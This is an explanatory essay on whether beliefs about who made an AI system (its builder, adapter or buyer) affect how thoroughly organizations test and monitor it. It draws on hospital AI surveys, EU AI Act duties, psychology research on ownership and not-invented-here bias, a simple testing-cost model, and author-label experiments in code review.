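# How an organization's beliefs about who made an AI system affect how hard it checks that system

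## Builders, adapters and buyers, and what it means to scrutinize an AI system

Many American hospitals use software to estimate how likely a patient is to get suddenly worse or to come back soon after discharge. Suppose two hospitals run the same risk model, with the same code and error rate. The first hospital's data team wrote the model, while the second hospital's copy came with its electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, from an outside vendor. The first hospital might go easy on the model because colleagues made it, or might check it harder because any failure would be the hospital's own. The second might distrust an outsider's product, or might assume the vendor has already tested it. The general question is whether people's beliefs about who made an AI system change how hard their organization looks for faults in it.

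### Three roles, often in one product

A builder is an organization that trains the model it uses or sells. An adapter takes a model that another organization trained and changes it by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples), writing standing instructions for it, or wrapping other software around it. A buyer purchases a finished product and uses it mostly as delivered.

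Lawyers and policy researchers use slightly different categories. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developers" for anyone who modifies another actor's foundation model, a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes. This is close to an adapter, and it excludes organizations that use a model without modifying it. The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "providers" and "deployers". According to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that hires a contractor to build a system and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider, even though it didn't build the system itself.

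One product can involve all three roles. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, recently made a legal model called Tenet. The Chinese startup Moonshot had trained the base model, Kimi K3, and released its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, Harvey and the training company Fireworks trained Kimi K3 further on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, rewarding it for work that met experts' grading criteria. Moonshot is therefore the builder, Harvey is the adapter, and the law firms that pay for Harvey's software are the buyers. Harvey also wants law firms to build their own specialized models, which would make those firms adapters too, two steps away from Moonshot.

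A single organization can also hold several roles at once. Of the hospitals that answered one survey, 26% had models from their record vendor and other companies as well as from their own staff, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The same committee may then have to judge both a colleague's model and a vendor's.

### Who made it, and who people think made it

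Harvey describes Tenet as its first post-trained open-weight model, which is accurate but clear only to readers who know the jargon. The Next Web's article *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* names Moonshot straight away, but a lawyer who reads only the headline could easily conclude that Harvey built the whole model. That conclusion is an authorship belief, which is what people in an organization think about who made a system, whether or not they are right.

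Mistakes of this kind are probably common inside organizations as well. About half of the American hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported some "self-developed" tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, think that most of these are commercial models the hospitals modified, for example through prompt engineering (writing instructions for a model). The survey listed the record vendor, a third party, the hospital itself and the public domain as possible developers, but had no option for adapting someone else's tool. Staff who had spent months adapting one could therefore reasonably tick "self-developed". The survey had no question about whether they also think of the whole system, including the base model, as theirs.

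People can be wrong about who made a model that is released anonymously. On March 11, 2026, a model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. Its specifications resembled what the Chinese press expected from DeepSeek's next model, and people came to suspect DeepSeek. A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said the model was its own, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. In August, programmers studied the error messages of another anonymously released model, Ox Alpha, and the way it split text into units. Most correctly suspected Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which confirmed that it had made the model, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*.

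Who actually made an AI system affects checking regardless of how anyone feels about the model, because the maker has the training records, can examine the model's internals, and may be held responsible for the harm it does. Psychological influences such as pride, loyalty and distrust of outsiders depend only on who people believe made the system. Someone who tested Hunter Alpha believing that DeepSeek had made it would have brought their opinion of DeepSeek to the test, and Xiaomi's actual role could not have affected their attitude.

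AI companies evidently think that names matter. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes how well-known AI companies test their models anonymously. It argues that programmers abroad may not bother to try a model with a little-known Chinese company's name on it, but that a mysterious code name gets them to click. The Standard's report describes the wish for unbiased feedback as a motive across the industry. This is weak evidence about scrutiny, because trying a model is different from searching it for faults. The anonymous models on OpenRouter were also free, which would attract users under any name.

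### What counts as scrutiny

Scrutiny here means how hard people look for faults before release, how hard they look during use, and how ready they are to act on what they find. An organization can be strict about one of these and lax about another.

Red-teaming before release means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the faults. The obvious measure is hours of skilled work per system, but for an organization with dozens of systems, the share it tested at all is easier to collect. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) use a measure of this second kind for ordinary testing, not red-teaming. They looked at local evaluation, which means testing a model on the organization's own data and cases instead of relying on the maker's figures. Hospitals were asked what proportion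 of their predictive models had been checked locally for accuracy, checked for bias, and monitored after going live. The researchers then counted how many of these three checks each hospital did for most or all of its models.

A count like this makes hospitals easy to compare, but it combines all of a hospital's models. A hospital with ten models of its own and ten from a vendor gets the same score whether it tests only its own or only the vendor's, so the score doesn't show which group it checks more.

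The second part is monitoring in use, and its natural measure is detection time, or how long a system goes wrong before anyone notices. Measuring this requires knowing when the fault began. Sometimes there is a record, as when a laboratory changes the units in which it reports a test and the risk scores are wrong from that day on. Otherwise, a researcher can introduce a fault and time how long it takes to be noticed. Detection times are comparable only for similar faults, since people notice within minutes when a model stops responding, but one that slowly gets worse for a small group of patients may run for years.

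The third part is trust in the output, which shows up in the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that users reject or change. This rate is misleading without knowing which outputs were wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations on each of two wards, and 100 are wrong on each. Nurses on both wards override 100 recommendations, a rate of 10%. On the first ward, 80 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, so the nurses caught most of the model's errors. On the second, only 10 were wrong, so the nurses mostly rejected correct recommendations. A fair comparison needs separate override rates for wrong and right outputs.

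### Four reasons why checking may differ

If builders and buyers differ in how much they check their systems, their beliefs about who made those systems could explain the difference. People may undervalue what comes from outside, which researchers call not-invented-here bias, or grow attached to what feels like their own. Three other possible explanations don't involve attitudes.

Two organizations may run different tests because they know different things about a system, without either being careless. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but may not know the failures. Williams and colleagues find a similar gap between builders and adapters. An adapter may know too little about the base model to find the risks its own changes create, and the builder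 cannot foresee every change that adapters will make. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving each task to whoever has the information and capability for it, or has substantially more of them than others in the chain. A buyer who follows that advice will leave some tests to the builder, which can look like neglect in a survey.

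An organization may know exactly which test it wants to run but lack the access to the system's internals that the test requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies building products on another firm's general-purpose model depend on that firm's assurances about how the model behaves. Yet access depends only loosely on who built the system. Harvey did not build Kimi K3, but it could adjust every major part of the network because Moonshot published the weights. A company that uses a closed model through a paid interface is also an adapter, but it cannot make such adjustments. The EU has tried to make access depend even less on authorship. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk sets out the relevant rules, as amended in July 2026, in *Article 25*. When a second company takes over as provider of a high-risk system (the Act's category for uses such as hiring), the first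 provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. A first provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses can avoid this duty.

Incentives and liability also matter, because testing costs money and organizations do more of it when someone will hold them to account. Under the same article, a distributor that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties, even if it has not altered the code, although a contract can allocate the duties otherwise. The distributor then has a strong new reason to test the system, even though its beliefs about who built it have not changed. For general-purpose models, the EU also considers computing power. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold at which an adapter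 has made a "new" model as one third of the computing that went into the original.

Buyers have lighter duties. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, buyers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. These duties start in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others, so for now they can explain little beyond European buyers' preparations. Vendors also have incentives to leave risk management to buyers. *Regulating AI Agents* describes settings in which software providers did this, although their customers often had little practical control over the software.

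In real organizations, the four explanations are hard to separate. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had developed their own predictive models, had high operating margins, or belonged to multi-hospital systems. Hospitals with high margins and those in systems are also the most likely to develop models. In the 2025 data of Richwine and colleagues, belonging to a system raised the chance of doing so by 43 percentage points among users of predictive AI. Possible reasons for skipping evaluation, according to the study the article covers, are cost, missing skills, a lack of financial reward, underestimating the possible harm, and the impression that nobody requires it. Any of these could produce a difference between builders and buyers even if nobody cared who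 made the system.

### Changing only the apparent author

The way out is to ask whether scrutiny changes when the system stays fixed and only its apparent author changes. In symbols, let scrutiny be *S*(*b*, *k*, *a*, *i*), where *b* is the authorship belief, *k* is knowledge, *a* is access, and *i* stands for incentives and liability. An ordinary comparison of builders with buyers measures

*S*(ours, *k*₁, *a*₁, *i*₁) − *S*(theirs, *k*₂, *a*₂, *i*₂),

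in which everything varies at once. The effect of belief alone is

*S*(ours, *k*, *a*, *i*) − *S*(theirs, *k*, *a*, *i*).

A researcher could test this directly by giving two similar teams the same model, documents, access and responsibility for failures, telling one team that colleagues made the model and the other that a vendor did, and comparing how many hours each team spent checking, how many faults it found and how often it overrode the model. No known experiment has done this with a whole AI system and an organization's own testing. Studies that change the stated author of a single piece of work, or that survey existing builders and buyers, are relevant only by analogy or after some correction for the other three explanations.

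Even in the clean version, the maker's name carries information. If a vendor's last three products failed, a team that checks the fourth harder is reasoning well, and that shouldn't be called bias. A team that hears "the vendor made it" may also suppose that the vendor has tested the system or will be liable if it fails. A good experiment would therefore tell both teams the same things about the maker's track record, the testing so far and who is responsible for harm. Any remaining difference in how hard the teams check would be much harder to defend as sound judgment.

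Both too little checking and misplaced suspicion can do harm. Too little checking lets faults through, and the damage can spread well beyond one organization. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to OpenAI's GPT, which could pass into countless products that depend on the model. If every adapter assumes that the builder has checked for the flaw, and the builder cannot see how adapters use the model, the flaw may reach patients or clients before anyone has looked for it. The harm from misplaced suspicion is harder to see. A hospital that distrusts a sound model because a vendor made it may repeat tests that the vendor did well, ignore correct warnings about patients, or reject the product and spend a year building a worse one. Reviewers' time is also limited, so extra hours spent on a system because of who made it leave less time for riskier systems.

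## Why people might check their own work less, or more

Psychologists and management researchers have studied how people judge things they have made, chosen or inherited. Some of the resulting theories predict that an organization will be more lenient with its own model, and others predict that it will be stricter. The evidence is all indirect, because the researchers measured prices, ratings, budgets and conversations, not how long anyone spent looking for faults in an AI system.

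### Labor, liking and ownership

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value a product more after assembling it oneself. Norton, Mochon and Ariely named it after the furniture company in *The IKEA Effect* (2012). In their simplest experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected an identical one that came ready-made. Each student then bid on the box, knowing they would have to buy it if their bid was high enough. Students who had assembled the box bid 78 cents on average, while those who had inspected it bid 48 cents.

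In another experiment, students folded paper frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own creations, while other students bid 5 cents for the same creations and 27 cents for ones by experienced folders. Another 14 students bid on their own cranes and guessed what the average student would bid. Their guesses averaged 21 cents, close to their own bids of 19 cents, so they seem to have thought the cranes were good, not just felt fond of them. This is more worrying for testing than fondness alone, because a developer who knows she is fond of her model can ask a colleague to look at it, but she has little reason to ask if she assumes any colleague would agree with her.

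The effect depended on people finishing the work and leaving it intact. People who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's set. Among people who built a set and then took it apart, the gap was only 14 cents, which could be due to chance. Students who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while students who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents. If this carries over to software, developers should be most attached to a model just after finishing it, when they are about to test it for release, and more open to criticism while it is half-built.

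Few people build an AI system alone, and Norton and colleagues suspect that joint projects weaken the effect by spreading ownership over many people. In *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had pairs of people build either one robot together or one each. Empathy for the robot rose in both arrangements. The results give no sign that sharing the work removes the attachment, although empathy is very different from a judgment about quality.

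How much someone would pay for a thing is also weak evidence of how hard they would look for its faults. Someone who bids more for a box may know that it wobbles. People also often take good care of what they value, so a team that loves its model might test it harder.

Psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine" or "ours", may explain why people value things more when they have worked on them. In a 2001 theoretical paper that reported no experiment, Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks proposed that this feeling grows as people control a thing, come to know it well and put themselves into it. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) again found that people pay more for what they assemble, and its results suggest that psychological ownership is the mechanism. But Tsumura and Yamada cite research on young children in which feelings of ownership alone could not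 explain why the children valued their own work more.

If Pierce and his co-authors are right, feeling that a model is one's own depends less on having trained it than on having steered it. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Only 52 people completed the survey, and most were heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks. Respondents felt ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output, and little when they had only approved its suggestions. They could feel ownership even of work they might not have managed alone. For the task they owned, 42% answered "definitely yes" when asked whether they could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. A company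 that could never have trained a base model may likewise feel that the product it adapted is entirely its own.

One of the survey's respondents did not understand much of an AI-written codebase, felt no responsibility for it and expected to be annoyed at having to patch it. Ownership may therefore reduce some kinds of checking and increase others. A team that feels a system is its own might do less red-teaming before release because it trusts its work, but more monitoring and repair afterwards because it feels responsible for the system.

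### Defending a choice, and trusting it too much

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with 240 business students, who played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division would get the first $10 million, and others learned that someone else had already chosen. All then read how the chosen division had done and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students who had made the first choice and saw it turn out badly gave the division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups each averaged less than $10 million.

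Participants in Staw's experiment were given the bad news in writing, so the experiment is more relevant to whether people act on a fault than to whether they find it. A builder's red team might find as many faults as an outsider would, but the managers who had approved the model might still release it.

In 1988, David Schoorman studied the same bias in supervisors' ratings of clerical employees. Supervisors who had supported hiring a person rated that person higher than supervisors who had played no part in the decision. Those who had opposed the hire but were overruled gave lower ratings. These supervisors had only chosen the employees, as a buyer chooses a product. By analogy, the hospital committee that chose a vendor's system would be lenient toward it, and a doctor who argued against the purchase would find more wrong with it. However, Schoorman could not assign supervisors to hiring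 decisions at random, and some of them may have been good judges of the candidates.

People can also misjudge their work when they have no decision to defend. For a 1987 study, Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced spreadsheet users to create three spreadsheets each. The users were quite confident that their spreadsheets were accurate, but 44% contained errors. This kind of overconfidence would make builders stop testing too early. Whether it would also make them check their own work less strictly than other people's is less clear, because Brown and Gould did not ask anyone to estimate the errors in a stranger's spreadsheet. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues later came closer to that comparison by showing people their own arguments as if someone else had made them.

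### Rejecting outside work is different from testing it

The classic study of not-invented-here bias measured how project groups' communication and performance varied with tenure. It did not test whether people who distrust outsiders inspect outside products more carefully. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, followed 50 project groups at the research facility of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the professionals in these groups listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers rated each group's performance from 1 to 7. Groups whose members had spent an average of less than a year and a half on the project scored 4.29. Those averaging between a year and a half and five years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and those averaging five years or more scored 4.07. Among groups averaging more than two and a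 half years, those with longer tenure had less contact with professionals outside the company. Katz and Allen concluded that long-standing teams cut themselves off from outside technology, as the syndrome predicts.

Katz and Allen's own figures support this less firmly than the study's fame suggests. Contact with vendors, suppliers and customers did not fall with tenure. Long-standing groups also talked less among themselves, although Katz and Allen had expected them to rely more on one another. In the 12 groups that did technical service work, the correlation between tenure and performance was −0.44. Controlling for contact with outside professionals weakened it to −0.36, while controlling for communication within the group weakened it to −0.20. Reduced communication within the group therefore explained more of the decline in performance than isolation from outsiders did, though 12 groups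 are too few to be sure. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline to both. Katz and Allen did not record whether any group had rejected an outside idea or how groups tested such ideas.

David Antons and Frank Piller defined the bias more exactly in 2015 as a negative attitude toward knowledge because it comes from outside. Chen (2020) writes in *Why do we not listen to outside wisdom and evidence?* that they think the attitude can serve five purposes. It can protect experts' self-esteem, express people's values, maintain a group's good opinion of itself, keep beliefs consistent and bring rewards, since creating something often earns more recognition than adopting it. Seeking those rewards is sensible for an employee even when it harms the employer.

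*Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) describes how a German engineering association with more than 3,100 member companies asked outsiders to solve six technical problems. The association received nearly 20 proposals for each problem, many of them feasible, but its members adopted none because their developers insisted on their own solutions. The researchers also surveyed 565 research and development projects and found that this attitude was associated with less use of outside knowledge and, through that, with less success. They also tested having people take the outsider's perspective as a countermeasure.

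Hannen and colleagues describe the attitude as a mental shortcut that saves people the effort of absorbing outside knowledge. If so, it should usually reduce testing, because testing also takes effort. An engineer who rejects a vendor's model on sight has examined it less than one who tests it for a week and then buys it. The bias could still increase testing when managers force an outside product on a team, because the team then has a reason to look for faults. Or the team might run the required tests and then ignore the system, overriding its correct outputs as well as its wrong ones.

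Reluctance to use outside technology may also be good judgment. In *Bridging the gap*, Weissenberger-Eibl and Hampel (2021) studied four attempts to bring outside technology into a German automotive company, and they blame not-invented-here attitudes for failure. But they also cite a study of 121 large American and European firms in which in-house innovation projects succeeded more often than open ones. Engineers may resist outside technology because it can be hard to fit to their company's own systems.

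Hannen and colleagues report that Hussinger and Wastyn (2016), in *In search for the not-invented-here syndrome*, found resistance to outside knowledge especially likely when it came from competitors. An AI company asked to use a rival's model should therefore resist more than a hospital buying from a software vendor. Surveys of hospitals and other buyers may miss the bias altogether, because the systems an organization could have tested don't include products it refused to buy.

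### Why insiders may get the harder review

Menon and Pfeffer (2003) argue in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* that managers often prefer outsiders' ideas, partly because they scrutinize inside work more closely. Fresh Choice, an American salad-buffet chain, admired a small competitor called Zoopa and copied its restaurant design and parts of its staff training. In 1997 it bought Zoopa. Fresh Choice's managers could now see food costs and waste previously hidden from them, and they lost interest in learning from the people they had admired. Within three months, all three of Zoopa's general managers had left.

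Xerox researchers began work in the mid-1990s on Documents.com, a web service for printing, summarizing and translating documents. They were about three years ahead of competitors, but by 1999 Xerox had stopped funding the project. It then sent two managers to assess Impresse, a young company with a similar product, as a possible partner or acquisition. Xerox's evaluators had called the in-house project an "ugly baby". It had a poor interface, no log-in names or passwords, and code that did not meet industry standards.

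These were real faults, and Xerox's managers could see them because they could inspect their own project. The theory is therefore partly about access. If Impresse had shown Xerox its code, the managers might have called that ugly too. Timing also complicates the case. By the time Xerox looked at Impresse, investors had valued the company highly, and the chief scientist of Xerox's research center thought this made the idea feel much less risky. That market evidence had not existed when the in-house project needed money.

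Menon and Pfeffer's other explanation is rivalry between colleagues, which does depend on who made the thing. They asked 110 business students to judge two hotel managers with similar results. One had copied a service from another hotel in the same chain, and the other had copied a competitor. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students gave the manager who copied the competitor a bonus of 57 and the other manager 42, and they rated the one who copied the competitor as more creative and competent. If borrowing from a colleague earns less credit and makes a rival for promotion look good, people have a reason to find fault with colleagues' work. In an AI company, a safety team that competes with the model's developers for money or influence might be harder on the company's own model than on an outsider's.

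Menon and Pfeffer's interviews also suggest why buyers might defer to a reputable vendor. A Xerox executive explained that managers had worked for years with the company's own scientists and had watched them "dream wild things". The managers knew much less about the people at Impresse, but they accepted the backing of famous investors as "external paper validation". A hospital could likewise accept a vendor's certificates and list of well-known customers in place of local evaluation. A good reputation has some value, but it is poor evidence of how a risk model will perform on that hospital's patients.

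A randomized study gives firmer evidence that familiarity makes reviewers stricter. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators at a leading university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, probably because experts notice more weaknesses in work they understand well. They also gave lower scores to very novel proposals.

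The evaluators were judging other people's proposals, so this effect comes from expertise, not authorship. By the same logic, engineers at an AI company would be strict with any language model, including a rival's, and a law firm without such engineers would be lenient with all of them.

### What a small change does to trust

Adapters often make only small changes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied a simple version of this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to stop using a forecasting algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it still forecasts better than they do. In three studies, participants with money at stake chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers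 severely restricted the changes. Participants who could make changes forecast better as a result.

A company that writes instructions for another firm's model also has a little control over a large system it did not build. By analogy, it will probably rely on that system more than a buyer who can't change anything would, even if its instructions don't fix the base model's faults. The company might then test its own instructions but trust the base model without checking it.

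This prediction is uncertain for several reasons. The participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm, not whether to test it, and relying on it was the better choice for them. They also changed individual forecasts, whereas an adapter changes the system before anyone uses it. Tsumura and Yamada mention a study in which customizing a chatbot had no direct effect on trust. People may also trust software without having control over it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point to widespread reliance on algorithmic advice, from search engines to spell-checkers. If buyers already trust an AI product they cannot change, giving them a few settings to adjust may not increase that trust much.

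### When to stop looking for a fault

Suppose a checker believes there is a probability *p* that a system contains one serious fault. Each hour of testing costs *c*, and missing the fault costs *L*. If the fault is there, *s* hours of testing find it with probability 1 − e^(−*ks*), where *k* measures how effective an hour of testing is. This model is an illustration, not a finding, and the numbers below are invented. It shows how a belief about authorship could affect testing, and how easily a researcher could mistake something else for that effect.

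The chance of missing a fault that is there is e^(−*ks*). The checker wants to minimize the cost of testing plus the expected loss:

*cs* + *pL*e^(−*ks*).

More testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. After *s* hours, further testing reduces the expected loss at a rate of *pLk*e^(−*ks*) per hour, so the checker should stop when this has fallen to *c*. At that point,

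e^(−*ks*) = *c*/(*pLk*), and so *s* = ln(*pLk*/*c*)/*k*.

Let a missed fault cost $1,000,000 and an hour of testing $200. Let *k* be 0.05, so that an hour has about a 5% chance of finding the fault, and let *p* be 0.2. The checker should then test for 78 hours and will miss 2% of such faults. Other values give other stopping points:

| Situation | Hours of testing | Chance of missing an existing fault |
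| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 78 | 2% |
| Checker thinks a fault half as likely (*p* = 0.1) | 64 | 4% |
| Missed fault costs half as much (*L* = $500,000) | 64 | 4% |
| Testing half as effective (*k* = 0.025) | 129 | 4% |

A builder who trusts colleagues might halve *p*, the estimated chance of a fault. A company whose contract makes a vendor pay half the damages would halve *L*, its loss from a missed fault. The two changes have exactly the same effect on checking, so a researcher cannot tell a belief about the maker from a difference in liability by counting the hours spent checking, even if they also count missed faults. A researcher who cannot hold liability constant could instead ask the checkers, before they start, how likely they think a fault is.

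Poor access lowers *k*, which can make hours of testing a misleading measure of distrust. A buyer who cannot see inside a model may test for 129 hours where the builder tests for 78, and still miss twice as many faults. As *k* falls further, hours rise to about 370 at *k* = 0.0027, then drop quickly to zero at *k* = 0.001, where even the first hour costs more than it can be expected to save. A buyer who does no testing may therefore distrust the vendor as much as anyone but have no test worth running.

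The model also shows roughly when favoritism becomes expensive. Suppose the true probability of a fault is 0.2. A team that trusts its own work and puts the probability at 0.1 saves 14 hours of testing, worth about $2,800, but adds $4,000 to its expected loss, so the mistake costs only about $1,200. A team that puts it at 0.02 stops testing after 32 hours, misses a fifth of such faults, and is about $27,000 worse off. Overconfidence in the tests can also do a lot of damage. A team that thinks its tests are twice as effective as they are (*k* = 0.1 instead of 0.05) stops after 46 hours, expecting to miss 1% of faults, but actually misses 10%.

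In the model, people fix every fault they find, so it doesn't account for Staw's result. An organization that finds a fault in its own system and releases the system anyway would look thorough on both measures.

### Predictions for builders, adapters and buyers

The table applies each theory to the three roles, on the assumption that the system and its faults are the same throughout.

| Theory | Builders | Adapters | Buyers |
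| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IKEA effect | Overrate a model they have just finished, and may check it less | The same, if adapting it took real work | Little effect, unless staff did much of the setup |
| Psychological ownership | Less red-teaming before release, more monitoring and repair afterwards | The same, perhaps even for the base model | Weak at first, stronger as staff gain control and familiarity |
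| Escalation of commitment | Slow to act on faults in a model they approved | Slow to abandon the base model they chose | Lenient if they chose the product, harsh if colleagues overruled them |
| Overconfidence | Stop testing too early | Stop too early on their own changes | No clear prediction about a vendor's work |
| Not-invented-here bias | Reject outside models, often without testing them | Resist a base model that managers impose, above all a competitor's | Reject products early, or look for faults in ones they did not want |
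| Closeness and rivalry (Menon and Pfeffer) | Harder on colleagues' models than on outsiders' | Harder on their own changes than on the base model | Easier on products they cannot see into |
| Expertise (Boudreau and colleagues) | Strict with any model in their field | Strict with the parts they understand | Mild, unless they employ specialists |
| Deference to a reputable vendor | No effect on their own models | Rely on a well-known builder's tests | Do less local evaluation |
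| Slight control (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Little to add, since they control the whole model | Rely more on the whole system after small changes | Rely more on a product they can adjust than on a fixed one |

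## Experiments that change only the apparent author

Researchers have isolated how beliefs about authorship affect reviewers' judgments of small pieces of work, such as an argument or a few lines of code. They give every reviewer the same work, randomly assign each one an author label (information, possibly false, about who or what produced the work), and compare the reviewers' judgments. Random assignment spreads skilled and careless reviewers evenly across the labels, so a clear difference in average judgment must come from the label.

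None of these experiments compares "our company made this" with "a vendor made this". The closest comparison is between people's own arguments and other people's. The experiments on code compare human authors with AI authors, or junior engineers with senior ones.

### People's own arguments, passed off as someone else's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tricked people into reviewing their own reasoning as if it were someone else's. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online. For each problem, participants picked one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their answer. For one problem, the answer and argument were actually the participant's own. To make the trick believable, the researchers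 misreported what the participant had first answered. People who had answered wrongly read that they had chosen the right answer, and people who had answered correctly read that they had chosen the most common wrong one.

About half of the participants noticed, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument and kept an answer they had never given. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%. Both times, people rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones.

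| Experiment | Rejected own argument for a wrong answer | Rejected own argument for a right answer | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 42 of 64 (66%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 60 of 108 (56%) |
| Second | 34 of 49 (69%) | 16 of 37 (43%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |

People had hardly questioned these arguments while writing them. In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. Among the 86 who later missed the trick, 20% of those with a wrong answer and 24% of those with a right answer changed it at this stage. Writing out their reasons had not helped them tell good answers from bad, but reading the same reasons did help when they thought a stranger had written them. If AI developers are similar, a team's report explaining why its own model is safe is weak evidence that anyone has looked hard for faults.

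Only about half of the improvement came from telling good arguments from bad. In the first experiment, the share of right answers among people who missed the trick rose from 41% to 62%. But most of them had started with a wrong answer, so rejecting 56% of the arguments at random would have raised the share to about 51%. People also rejected more than 40% of their own arguments for right answers, much as a suspicious buyer might reject a sound model.

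Leaving out the people who noticed may have distorted the results. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had not. An article in Discover, also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, raises the possibility that some participants were not paying much attention. That could explain why they wrote weak arguments and then failed to recognize them, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones.

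A bigger problem for the question of authorship is that the trick made participants believe both that someone else had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues believe that disagreement itself makes people check more carefully, and that people check any argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. However, Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to affect how much effort people put into understanding the reasons.

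If they are right, an organization's belief about who made a system could change how long it examines the system without changing what it concludes from a given amount of examination. Leniency might also depend less on who built a system than on who has already decided that it works. That would fit Schoorman's finding that supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had wanted to hire.

### Code from people, from AI and from junior colleagues

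A colleague usually reviews a programmer's code changes before they take effect. Review tools show who wrote each change and, increasingly, whether the author used AI. Researchers can therefore vary this information without making the task seem strange.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code (1,788 reviews in total). The researchers randomly varied the fictional author's title, which was either junior ("Level 1") or senior ("Principal"), and a sentence in the code's description stating whether the author had used AI.

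The AI label made almost no difference. Engineers rated authors labelled as having used AI slightly less competent (*d* = −0.07), but the gap could easily be due to chance. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. Engineers considered the same code lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's, and they rated that author about 0.18 standard deviations less competent. The effect of the junior title did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers.

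Earlier studies had found a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Gai, Hou and Tu at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI less competent (*d* = −0.31). The penalty came from reviewers who did not use AI themselves (*d* = −0.46) and was close to zero among those who did (*d* = −0.02). At Microsoft, 98% of participants used AI to write code, so the two results are compatible. They do not prove that using AI makes reviewers fairer to it, because engineers who already think badly of AI are less likely to use it. Outside programming, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI. That penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

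The Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the sentence about AI. Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed it, though some clearly had. Of 238 written comments on reviews with the AI label, 28 mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people may stop noticing such labels where nearly every change carries one. A company used to AI-written code might then show no bias because nobody reads the label.

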